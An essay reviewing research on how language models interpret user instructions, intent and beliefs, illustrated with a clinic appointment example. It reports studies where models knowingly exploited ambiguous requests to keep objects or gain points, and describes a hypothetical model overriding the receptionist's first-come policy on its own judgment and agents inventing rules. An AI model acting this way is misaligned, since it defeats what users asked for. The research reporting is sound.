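The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize both the letter and the spirit of the one with higher authority. If an instruction leaves details open, especially when the model is acting on its own, the model should fill them in while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with a new version of the rules in 2025, also describes models as working to understand the user's goals and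 clarifying uncertain details.

OpenAI also has a set of 596 test prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. One is that the model must try to follow all applicable instructions. This doesn't help with "the patient who rang first", because a model trying to follow the instruction still has to work out what would count as following it.

Whether this guidance favours the user's words or the person the user has in mind depends on the circumstances. If the log records that Mr Okafor can't come on Thursday, Anthropic's rules favour cancelling his appointment and perhaps mentioning that Mrs Lind rang first. Cancelling hers would be too literal and would ignore a standard that the receptionist surely takes for granted, that patients shouldn't lose appointments they want to keep. If the clinic has promised the Wednesday slot to the first caller, the same rules favour cancelling Mrs Lind's, since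 the receptionist would want this if she had seen the log. If the log gives only times, both companies' rules seem to favour checking with the receptionist before cancelling anything.

The log might even contain a colleague's note that reads "Please cancel Okafor, Thursday". Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as commands, so the authority to cancel comes from the receptionist's instruction. The note is strong evidence of what she means by it.

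OpenAI's distinction between letter and spirit matters if the clinic has given the model a rule such as "Never cancel an appointment unless the patient has asked". If Mrs Lind rang only about opening hours, the rule forbids cancelling her appointment. If she rang to claim the Wednesday slot, she may never have said "cancel", but she knew that the new appointment would replace the old one, so cancelling the old one is within the spirit of the rule.

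Letting a model go by the spirit of its instructions is risky. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that models must take account of implicit requests and the spirit of rules for the system to work well, but he expects this to have unfortunate results as models become more capable. He says that language models are good at "do what I mean" and that it helps, but he doesn't think telling them to do it will ultimately prevent those results. At the clinic, a model might reason that the appointment book is really meant to get the sickest patients seen soonest, and give Mrs Lind's Wednesday slot to someone with a worse cough, even though she rang first. This might be a better policy than first come, first served, but the receptionist didn't ask for it.

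## Experiments on whether models track how a user thinks of something

In an earlier example, the receptionist wrote that she didn't think this morning's caller was one of the clinic's patients, though he was in fact Mr Okafor, patient 4471. Suppose the model can see this from the phone log. We can use her message to test the model for three abilities:

1. Finding the referent. We ask the model to open the caller's record, and see whether it opens record 4471.
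2. Linking two descriptions of him. We tell it that the caller has moved house, and ask whether patient 4471's address is up to date.
3. Keeping the descriptions apart on her behalf. We ask whether she thinks that patient 4471 isn't a patient. The right answer is no.

A right answer to the question about her means little on its own. A model that had never connected the caller with patient 4471 would also answer no, but only because it lacked the same connection she does, as Quine's Ralph does with Ortcutt. A model that turns every description into a patient number would get the address right but attribute an absurd belief to her. A model should link the descriptions when the question is about the man, but not when it is about what she thinks. It could do this without representing him the way she does. Most experiments test only one of these abilities.

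### Finding the referent and linking descriptions

Researchers have tested computers on finding referents since at least the 1960s, mostly by asking which phrases in a text refer to the same thing (coreference). In "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", for example, the program should pair "he" with "Robert". Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that recent language models do well on the standard tests but often fail after slight changes to the context that one wouldn't expect to trouble a person. The standard tests also define coreference differently from one another and rank the same programs differently, so a high score on one is hard to interpret. Even a model that always pairs "he" with "Mr Okafor" could open the wrong record, because pairing the phrases doesn't require identifying the person they refer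 to.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas were active along the way, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had apparently worked out which state the description picks out and used the result, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. This bears on how a model finds what a description refers to, but the experiment didn't test how it would answer a user who thinks Dallas is in Oklahoma.

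Linking is less reliable when the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. They called this the *reversal curse*, meaning that a model trained on "A is B" often can't state that B is A. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Later researchers reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text.

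The curse mostly disappears if "A is B" is in the conversation and not just in the training data. If the receptionist types that this morning's caller is patient 4471, the model should be able to identify the caller from the number. But if a clinic trained a model on sentences like "Patient 4471 is Mr Okafor", instead of letting it search the records, the model might be unable to give Mr Okafor's number. It would have stored the fact under only one description, which is a failure to link descriptions and has nothing to do with respecting anyone's point of view.

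### Strong transparency

Belief reports may be harder to learn from text than other sentences. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, provide a way to make this idea precise. They start from Bender and Koller's question of whether a system that had only seen code could work out what the code does. Code often contains assertions, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which programmers add to check that two expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must then represent each expression so that one can tell from the representations alone which expressions are equal in which contexts.

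The learner can do this if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In a simple language of sums, for example, "2+6" is 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4". The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the target expression, and stops at the first one that does. It represents the expression by that string's position in the order. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself, but it is far too slow to be practical. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they are equal on their own, and strong transparency guarantees that they are then equal in any context.

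Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because "x" can be 2 in one place and 3 in another. Merrill and colleagues show that this can make the learner's task impossible. They describe a family of languages that differ only in the value of M, which can be any whole number or infinity. If the learner asks whether various numbers are less than M and the answer is always yes, M may be infinite or just larger than every number tried, so no finite number of questions is enough. They don't claim that this carries over directly to natural language, though they expect natural language to be harder to understand than code.

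Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, connect this with opacity. They prove that no language with opaque contexts is strongly transparent, as long as it is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends only on what its parts mean in that sentence. In their example, Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, since she doesn't know they are the same man. Write M(e) for the meaning of e, and f for the rule that combines the meanings of the parts. Now suppose that English is strongly transparent:

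1. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, so M(Superman) = M(Clark Kent).
2. By strong transparency, each name means the same in the sentence as it does on its own. "Lois Lane believes" and "is a hero" also keep their meanings, whichever name comes between them.
3. So f(M(Lois Lane believes), M(Superman), M(is a hero)) = f(M(Lois Lane believes), M(Clark Kent), M(is a hero)).
4. So the two sentences have the same meaning. But they don't, because one could be true and the other false. Therefore English isn't strongly transparent.

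The proof is valid, but philosophers can reject what it assumes about the example. Anyone persuaded by Heck that two names of one person can differ in meaning will deny the first step. Salmon, who holds that we report only that someone believes something in some way or other, will deny that the sentences differ in truth value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could give the two names different meanings, but they prefer the view that names ordinarily contribute only their referents and that a word like "believes" makes them contribute something else.

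### Logic with and without side effects

The theorem doesn't establish how well real models learn languages that aren't strongly transparent, so Wu and colleagues ran an experiment. They made up a strongly transparent language from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". They trained a model with the design of a small GPT-2 on equations between sentences with the same value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". Then they froze the model and trained a simple probe to use its representations of two new sentences to predict whether they had the same value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about 50% when the model had random weights.

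They then altered the language so that "not T" and "not F" also changed what T or F meant in certain other parts of the sentence. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. When the model evaluated sentences itself, without a probe, its average accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 91.1%, though the results for the altered language varied a lot. A second model, trained to fill in gaps as Google's BERT was, did no better than chance on the altered language by either measure. So context-dependent meanings made the language harder to learn, but the GPT-2-style model still learned a good deal of it. These results are relevant to linking because the model had to treat differently worded expressions as having the same value.

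The model also needed equations that paired a sentence with itself. When its training data paired different sentences only as *a = b*, it stayed at chance, and adding the reversed equations, *b = a*, didn't help. Adding *a = a* and *b = b* instead raised accuracy to 92.7%, and using all four forms gave the 98.8%. The model seems to have learned what the equals sign means from equations as uninformative as "Hesperus is Hesperus".

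### Opacity in older models

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018) on English, so these results are dated. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" don't, because she may want to meet her neighbour Yuri without knowing that he has been to space. They used only names and descriptions that the model could already link when prompted, so the test measured whether it could still treat them as different where the sentence required it.

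A probe trained on the models' representations classified every simple pair correctly, but it could do this by detecting a verb such as "wants" alone. Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one of the two phrases. Accuracy fell to about chance, at 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT.

I̶t would be a mistake to conclude much about current assistants from this.

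The models were small and had no training in following instructions, and the probe's only input was a list of numbers summarizing each sentence. A model could fail this test and still answer correctly if asked whether she wants to meet the first person in space. Wu and colleagues suspect that people without training would call many of the opaque pairs equivalent.

*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) claims more generally that deep neural networks are "purely extensional", or sensitive only to what expressions stand for, and so can't handle opaque contexts. Its example is "It will always be the case that ... is 5". The sentence is true if we fill the gap with "2 + 3", but may not be if we fill it with "the number of UN countries with veto power", since that number could change. The claim is hard to accept for networks in general. A language model receives words, not referents,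 and has to learn that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" go together, so we might expect it to have more trouble linking names than keeping them apart. Also, the GPT-2-style model did much better than chance on the altered logic, in which T doesn't always stand for the same thing.

### "Do I believe that?"

Researchers have done more to test whether recent models can distinguish a false belief from the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presents KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. It puts 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false, into thirteen kinds of question. Four ask whether a sentence p is true, with no introduction or after "p", "I know that p" or "I believe that p". Two ask about the user's belief: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", and the same with "really believe". Four ask about the beliefs of James or Mary, sometimes adding that the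 other one doesn't believe p. The last three ask what James knows about what Mary knows.

The right answer to "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is always yes. When a user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", the words after "that" specify what she believes, so her statement is true if she believes it, even if cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. A hearer therefore has to interpret p the way the user does. "Know" is different because nobody can know something false. When a user claims to know a false p, KaBLE doesn't count any particular answer to "Is it true that p?" as correct.

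Suzgun and colleagues report that models confirmed, on average, 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. When the false belief belonged to someone else, such as James or Mary, models confirmed it 80.7% of the time. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study, covering 24 models, in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, accuracy fell by only 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones.

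Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Llama 3.3 70B answered 94.2% of the questions about false beliefs correctly, but only 63.6% when they were worded "Do I really believe", even though KaBLE accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct answers to that wording.

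James Zou, the senior author, explains why this matters in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Suppose a user tells ChatGPT she believes that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. Zou says ChatGPT will explain that the figure is a myth instead of answering "10%". Helping her requires understanding what she believes, even if the next step is correcting it.

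The difference between "I" and "James" is the most informative result. A model that answers correctly about James can evidently represent a false belief as somebody's belief, so something else must go wrong when the belief is the user's. The question itself may be part of the cause. People who have just said what they believe don't normally ask whether they believe it, so a hearer might reasonably suppose that they want to know if they are right.

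### Checking the facts instead

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found evidence for an explanation of this kind. They gave KaBLE's question about the user's belief to ten open-weight models, including some from the Qwen 3.5 family, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. One would expect this if the models were judging whether the claim was true, since they would tend to reject a doubt about something true.

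In about 43% of the answers that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model checked in its reasoning whether the claim was true, although nobody had asked it to. When the claim was false, these answers were right 25.1% of the time, while the other answers were right 75.8% of the time. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows the percentage of false beliefs that the models correctly confirmed with each instruction.

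| Expression | No instruction | Check required | Check permitted | Check forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

If adding a sentence to the prompt brings out an ability, the model presumably already had it. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models mostly confuse reporting the belief with checking whether it is true. They also weakened the models' attention to the claim while the models answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to say whether the claims were true. It made little or no consistent difference in the other models. They didn't test any closed models, so the results may not apply to the leading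 assistants of 2026.

A clinic shouldn't simply forbid its model to check facts, though, since the receptionist still needs to hear that the caller is a patient.

KaBLE tests whether a model separates belief from fact, not whether it separates two descriptions of one man. Because the question repeats the belief word for word, a model can also get it right by copying. A small change would make it a test of opacity: "I believe that the man who rang this morning isn't a patient. Do I believe that patient 4471 isn't a patient?" Here the model should not answer yes, even if it can tell from the log that the man who rang is patient 4471.

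### What people imply and what they could see

Users usually state their beliefs without saying "I believe". If the receptionist writes "Mr Okafor rang", the model has to infer that she thinks he did. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that this connection between saying and believing makes it absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on 12 models. The models generally accepted them less than ordinary sentences but more than contradictions, as people do. Acceptance rose sharply when the speaker was only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. With reasoning switched on, the average rise was 53 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

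Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these verdicts by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what it would say if its evidence showed that something was true but it didn't believe it. The models said they would only deny it. But when someone else said "p, but I don't believe it", the models thought the speaker might be in this situation, even though they would have said something different in it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models are recalling a rule about such sentences.

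This is only indirectly relevant to keeping descriptions apart. To interpret "Mr Okafor rang", the model may need only the rule that people believe what they assert. But the receptionist's message looks nothing like an example from a philosophy book, so we can't assume that a model that knows about Moore's paradox will apply the rule to her.

Sometimes a hearer has to work out what someone believes from what they had a chance to see. In the usual test, a character leaves the room, someone moves an object, and the test-taker must say where the character will look for it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, both people and models got nearly everything right. But models like ChatGPT had already failed on versions of the story with small changes, such as transparent containers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models,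 says earlier work commonly found that models are somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but less so than people, and that minor changes to the story lead them to make mistakes.

Models that reason before they answer seem to do better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that they got only two of the altered stories completely wrong. In another story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes", and a model inferred that he would still believe it contained toys because he had put them there. The clinic's model needs to reason similarly about the receptionist, who heard the caller's voice but hasn't read the log. Like KaBLE, these stories test whether a model can distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

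### Where a model separates belief from reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked inside models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for a separation between what someone believes and what is true. They gave the models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it is. They then copied a small part of a model's internal activity on one text into its activity on another and checked how the answer changed.

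They found two parts. One holds the colour. When they copied it from a text with a different colour, the model's answer changed to that colour. The colour part they found using questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about the real cup, so it doesn't by itself mark the colour as believed or real. The other part, which they call a *router*, is active at the end of the question. When they copied the belief router from a text about a different object in a different colour, a model that would have given the cup's real colour gave the colour Anna believed it to be, and never the colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

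The models could also infer a belief from what a character saw. If Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, then Carol should think it is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed whom Carol saw, the models' answer changed in about 99% of cases.

This is better evidence than test scores that the models distinguish belief from fact, because it shows that they use the distinction to produce their answers. The evidence comes from short texts about colours and involves the beliefs of characters, not users, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything in the models is a belief. But something similar might work for identities. If the receptionist thinks the caller was Mr Hale, but he was Mr Okafor, the model could answer "Mr Hale" when asked who she thinks rang and "Mr Okafor" when asked who rang.

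It would be harder if she had no idea who rang. The model should then answer that she doesn't know, since she would have no name in mind. When the question about the cup didn't specify whether it was about Anna's belief or the facts, the models usually gave the real colour. If a model also fell back on the facts when she had no belief about who rang, it would wrongly say that she thinks it was patient 4471.

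## Experiments on how reliably models recover what a user wants

A receptionist can ask for one thing in many ways. "Cancel Mr Okafor's appointment" and "Take Mr Okafor off Thursday's list" should have the same effect, and "Cancel Mr Hale's appointment" should have a different one. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this idea into a definition. A model understands what users intend if it meets two conditions:

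1. Consistency: if two prompts have the same intent, the model responds to them in the same way.
2. Sensitivity: if two prompts have different intents, the model responds to them differently.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the conditions compare the probabilities of all its possible answers. In a more relaxed version, an evaluator decides which prompts share an intent and which answers count as the same, so "three" and "3" can be one answer.

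A model can pass this test without understanding the user, because neither condition requires its answers to be right. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that the answers can be wrong, giving the example of a model that has only seen economic data from 2020 and gives the same outdated figures however one asks for today's. A clinic's model could also meet both conditions if it cancelled Mr Hale's appointment whenever the receptionist asked it to cancel Mr Okafor's, and vice versa.

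To measure how nearly models meet the conditions, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for a numerical estimate, on subjects such as transport and personal finance. They gave each question different intents by changing a detail, such as someone's income, and then reworded it in ten ways. Five models answered every version many times, about 1.77 million answers in all. The variation in these answers splits into shares that add up to 1:

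- **Intent sensitivity (IS)** is the share that comes from changes of intent.
- **Articulation sensitivity (AS)** is the share that comes from changes of wording when the intent stays the same.
- **Model uncertainty (MU)** is what remains when the model gets exactly the same prompt again.

Changes of intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, and around 50% in the three larger ones, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

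A weak model can therefore score well on one of the measures. Suppose a small model has an IS of 0.2 and an AS of 0.05, and a large one has 0.5 and 0.2. Intent's share of the variation that the prompt explains, IS/(IS + AS), is 80% for the small model and only 71% for the large one. But the small model hardly responds to anything. Kunievsky and Evans therefore take the harmonic mean of this ratio and IS, which gives the small model 0.32 and the large one 0.59. In the actual experiment, the larger models also scored higher on this combined index, although the 70-billion-parameter model was only modestly better than the 12-billion one. These models are well behind the leading ones of 2026, and guessing quantities is a small part of what people ask models to do.

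### Deciding which rewordings keep the intent

Before the test can begin, someone has to decide which prompts share an intent. Suppose the prompts are "Cancel the appointment of the man who rang this morning" and "Cancel patient 4471's appointment", and the man who rang is patient 4471. On the referential view, these prompts share an intent, so a model that responds to them differently is too sensitive to wording. A defender of the descriptive view can say that they require thinking of the man in different ways, and that a model with no phone log is right to ask who rang in response to the first and cancel in response to the second. Counting the two prompts as one intent would lower this model's score, even though its responses are sensible.

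Kunievsky and Evans reworded each question by translating it through a series of languages and back into English. GPT-4.1 then removed versions that had changed the meaning, and people checked that the remaining ones had largely kept it. A translator will normally translate a description like "the man who rang this morning" rather than replace it with a number, so this method mostly produces rewordings that both views accept, and the results don't favour either view.

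Their idea of intent is in one way looser than both. They identify a user's intent with the responses she wants, so prompts about different things can share an intent. For example, one prompt asks whether a fair coin will land heads, and another asks whether a number drawn at random between −1 and 1 is positive. The model must answer both prompts with 1 or 0, and should give each answer half the time, so they treat the two prompts as having the same intent. But someone who thought the coin question was about a number would have misunderstood it on any view.

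### Understanding a request and not doing what the user wanted

If a user doesn't get what she wanted, the model may have misread her, or it may have read her correctly and done something else. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tried to tell these two cases apart. In their first experiment, they told a model to keep as many of its gold rings (or pencils, or sports cars) as it could while still complying with the user, who then asked for "some". A model that hands over one ring has complied in a sense, but hasn't done what the user almost certainly wanted.

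In a separate question, they asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models answered "more than one" every time. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the eleven, but it gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. Other models that answered the question correctly, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave more than one.

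In another experiment, the model played a card game with an ambiguous rule: a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model's card was a heart on a black background with an H. If the letter alone is enough, the model earns 10 points. If the card must also be diamond-shaped, the model earns 90. Choi and colleagues repeated the game with the points swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing overall. Among the closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often changed its reading to suit its score, though far from every time. The larger models nearly always followed the rule when both readings gave the same score.

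The ring experiment is better evidence than the card game that the models understood what the other person wanted. In the card game, Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the opponent would like them to get more points or fewer, which a model can answer without any idea of what the rule's author meant. A version about tax law is even harder to interpret, because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less, some reasoning that high rates can reduce revenue. When such a model chose the lower rate, it wasn't going against what it thought the government wanted.

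Even with the rings, a correct answer to a separate question shows only that the model could work out what the user wanted, not that it did so before giving away one ring. In an example with pencils, Llama 3.1 70B wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that it would choose the smallest quantity so that it could keep as many pencils as possible. This suggests that it chose the reading deliberately, but Choi and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not explain what it does. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't establish how often today's models would behave this way.

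The same conflict could arise at the clinic. Suppose the manager has told the model to keep as many slots free as possible, and the receptionist writes "Offer Mrs Lind some times next week". If the model offers only Tuesday at 8.10, the receptionist may explain what "some" means. That would help if the model had misread her request. But if the model can already state, when asked, that she wanted Mrs Lind to have a choice, explaining won't help, and somebody needs to change the manager's instruction or how the model handles conflicts.

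### Noticing that there are two readings

Before a model can choose between readings or ask about them, something in it has to respond to the ambiguity. "Ring the patient with the new number" has the same structure as a textbook example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope". In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from 40 ambiguous sentences, including the telescope one, and made 1,529 sentences by changing words. The telescope sentence stays ambiguous if "telescope" is replaced with "binoculars", but not if it is replaced with "book", because a book isn't something people see with.

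They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. On sentences like the one about the telescope, average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, and one model, Gemma, answered yes for nearly every sentence. But when Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma and Llama 3, the probes distinguished ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones with at least 90% accuracy at some points in the sentence. So a model may contain this information even if it can't answer the question correctly. However, they trained and tested the probes on 142 variants of a single sentence. A probe could do well on these by detecting words for things one can see with, rather than ambiguity in general.

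Larger models also do badly if they have to answer immediately. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, whether each of 5,712 Chinese sentences was ambiguous. The most accurate model was right 63% of the time, while always answering "not ambiguous" would have been right 58% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step usually improved their answers substantially.

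Tests like these may underestimate how well a model would handle an ambiguous request in practice. People often settle on the sensible reading of an ambiguous sentence without noticing the other, so they can't report that it was ambiguous. But a model that misses the other reading won't ask which one the user meant, and the sensible reading is sometimes wrong.

### What users leave out

Many requests have only one reading but leave out much of what the user wants. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 requirements that a user might have for one of three tasks. The researchers put some of the requirements in the prompt, left out the others, and checked which ones the output met. The models could often guess unstated requirements, but they did so inconsistently, and after an update they were more likely to stop meeting these than the stated ones. Putting all the requirements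 in one prompt also made the models do worse.

Sometimes a user can't state a requirement because she doesn't know about it. The main example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent (a model that can read, write and run programs) to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the payments had usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so customers will pay twice if the agent does exactly what the owner asked.

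An agent that does this shares the owner's false belief that the payments failed, which it could have corrected by checking the records. It hasn't misunderstood the owner in the sense that the referential and descriptive views disagree about, because it identified the right checkout and the right payments, and the owner did mean it to add a retry. It hasn't exploited a loophole either. In 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

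One experiment used 64 tasks with five requirements each. The user's opening instruction never covered more than two of the five, but the agent could discover the others from the code, the records or trial runs. Each of the eight leading models tested scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks at the first attempt when it had all the requirements, and 10.9% when it had the partial instruction. After four attempts, with the user explaining what had gone wrong after each failure, it reached 29.7%. The best model after four attempts, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, reached 62.5%, compared with 81.3% on the full instruction.

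Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models. In 25 of them, the agent made up a rule although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent's own trial run printed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. Liu and colleagues designed every task to have a large gap between what the user says and what the job requires, so the size of the drop isn't an estimate of how often models fail on ordinary requests. They also used another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to play the users.

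### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often supply what they left out a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message to the model being tested. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

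A model that knows only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 may answer that he needs three hours. If the user then mentions that 8 snowballs melt every hour, the right answer becomes five hours.

Fifteen models, from small ones up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted six kinds of task, including writing code and querying databases. They scored about 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at the start, and about 65% when they received the same information in pieces. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%. Scores dropped even in conversations of two turns. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse when the information came in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew a great deal.

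Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check whether the rewording caused the failures. If a model can do the task from the list but not from the conversation, the rewording isn't the cause. They found that models often made assumptions early in the conversation, offered a complete answer too soon, and then relied on it too heavily when more information arrived. Nobody had told the models to expect more information or to ask for it, so this is some evidence of what they do by default. However, the models tested were from early 2025, and the simulated conversations were tidier than real ones because the user always ended up supplying everything the model needed. Laban and colleagues therefore think the drop would probably be larger with real users.

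### Coding agents that ask first

The most recent models have done better at asking, at least when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 programming tasks on jobs from the freelancing website Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, who has the full requirements. It can ask any number of questions, but only before it starts writing the program.

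When the agent has finished asking questions, two copies of it continue separately. One writes the program, which has to pass every test. The other answers questions about what the client wants, of which there are 512 across all the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models on both parts. 67% of its programs passed, and it scored 87.5% on the questions about the client. Claude Opus 5 scored 63% and 84.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% and 84.3%.

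For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured how much the conversation had helped. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed.

| Model | No conversation with the client | Agent questions the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking made a large difference, but these agents still missed a good deal that the client would have told them. An agent can also misunderstand an answer. Of the requirements that the client had fully explained by the end of the conversation, the models later described 2.8% to 6.4% incorrectly. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all the requirements, a model correctly described what the client wanted but wrote a program that failed the test for it. As with the gold rings, the model's behaviour didn't match its answer about what someone wanted, but here that was probably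 because the programming was hard.

Agents seem to be better at finding out the general aim than the details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) uses a checked list of what coding agents need to know to measure how much three of them establish before they start writing code. All three were most reliable on the purpose and scope of the job. Claude Code covered 54.2% of what it needed to know about how the code is organised. Codex covered 42.0% of this, and 41.9% of what it needed to know about the meaning of the data.

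Li and colleagues told their agents to clear up critical details before starting, so none of this shows that the newest agents would ask without such an instruction. The model at the clinic may not have one.

### How people check that they have understood

People usually check understanding without being told to, through a process that the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues call *grounding*. After a speaker says something, the hearer gives some evidence of having understood it, and they continue until both believe that the hearer has understood well enough for their current purpose. The evidence may be a nod, an "uh-huh", or a sensible next remark. When a misunderstanding would matter more, the hearer may repeat what the speaker said, as people do with telephone numbers.

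Suppose the receptionist calls to a colleague, "Cancel the one who rang first". The colleague asks, "Okafor?" and the receptionist says, "Yes". The exchange takes about two seconds, and if the colleague had said "Lind?", the receptionist could have corrected the mistake immediately.

In a well-known experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person told another, who couldn't see her, how to arrange a set of cards showing odd shapes. At first the pairs needed long descriptions, with suggestions and corrections from both sides. After a few rounds they could just say "the ice skater". Together they had worked out a way of thinking of the shape that each knew the other would recognise. This fits Prosser's idea that people share a way of thinking when each recognises the other's words and accepts correction, though the pairs only needed to find the right card.

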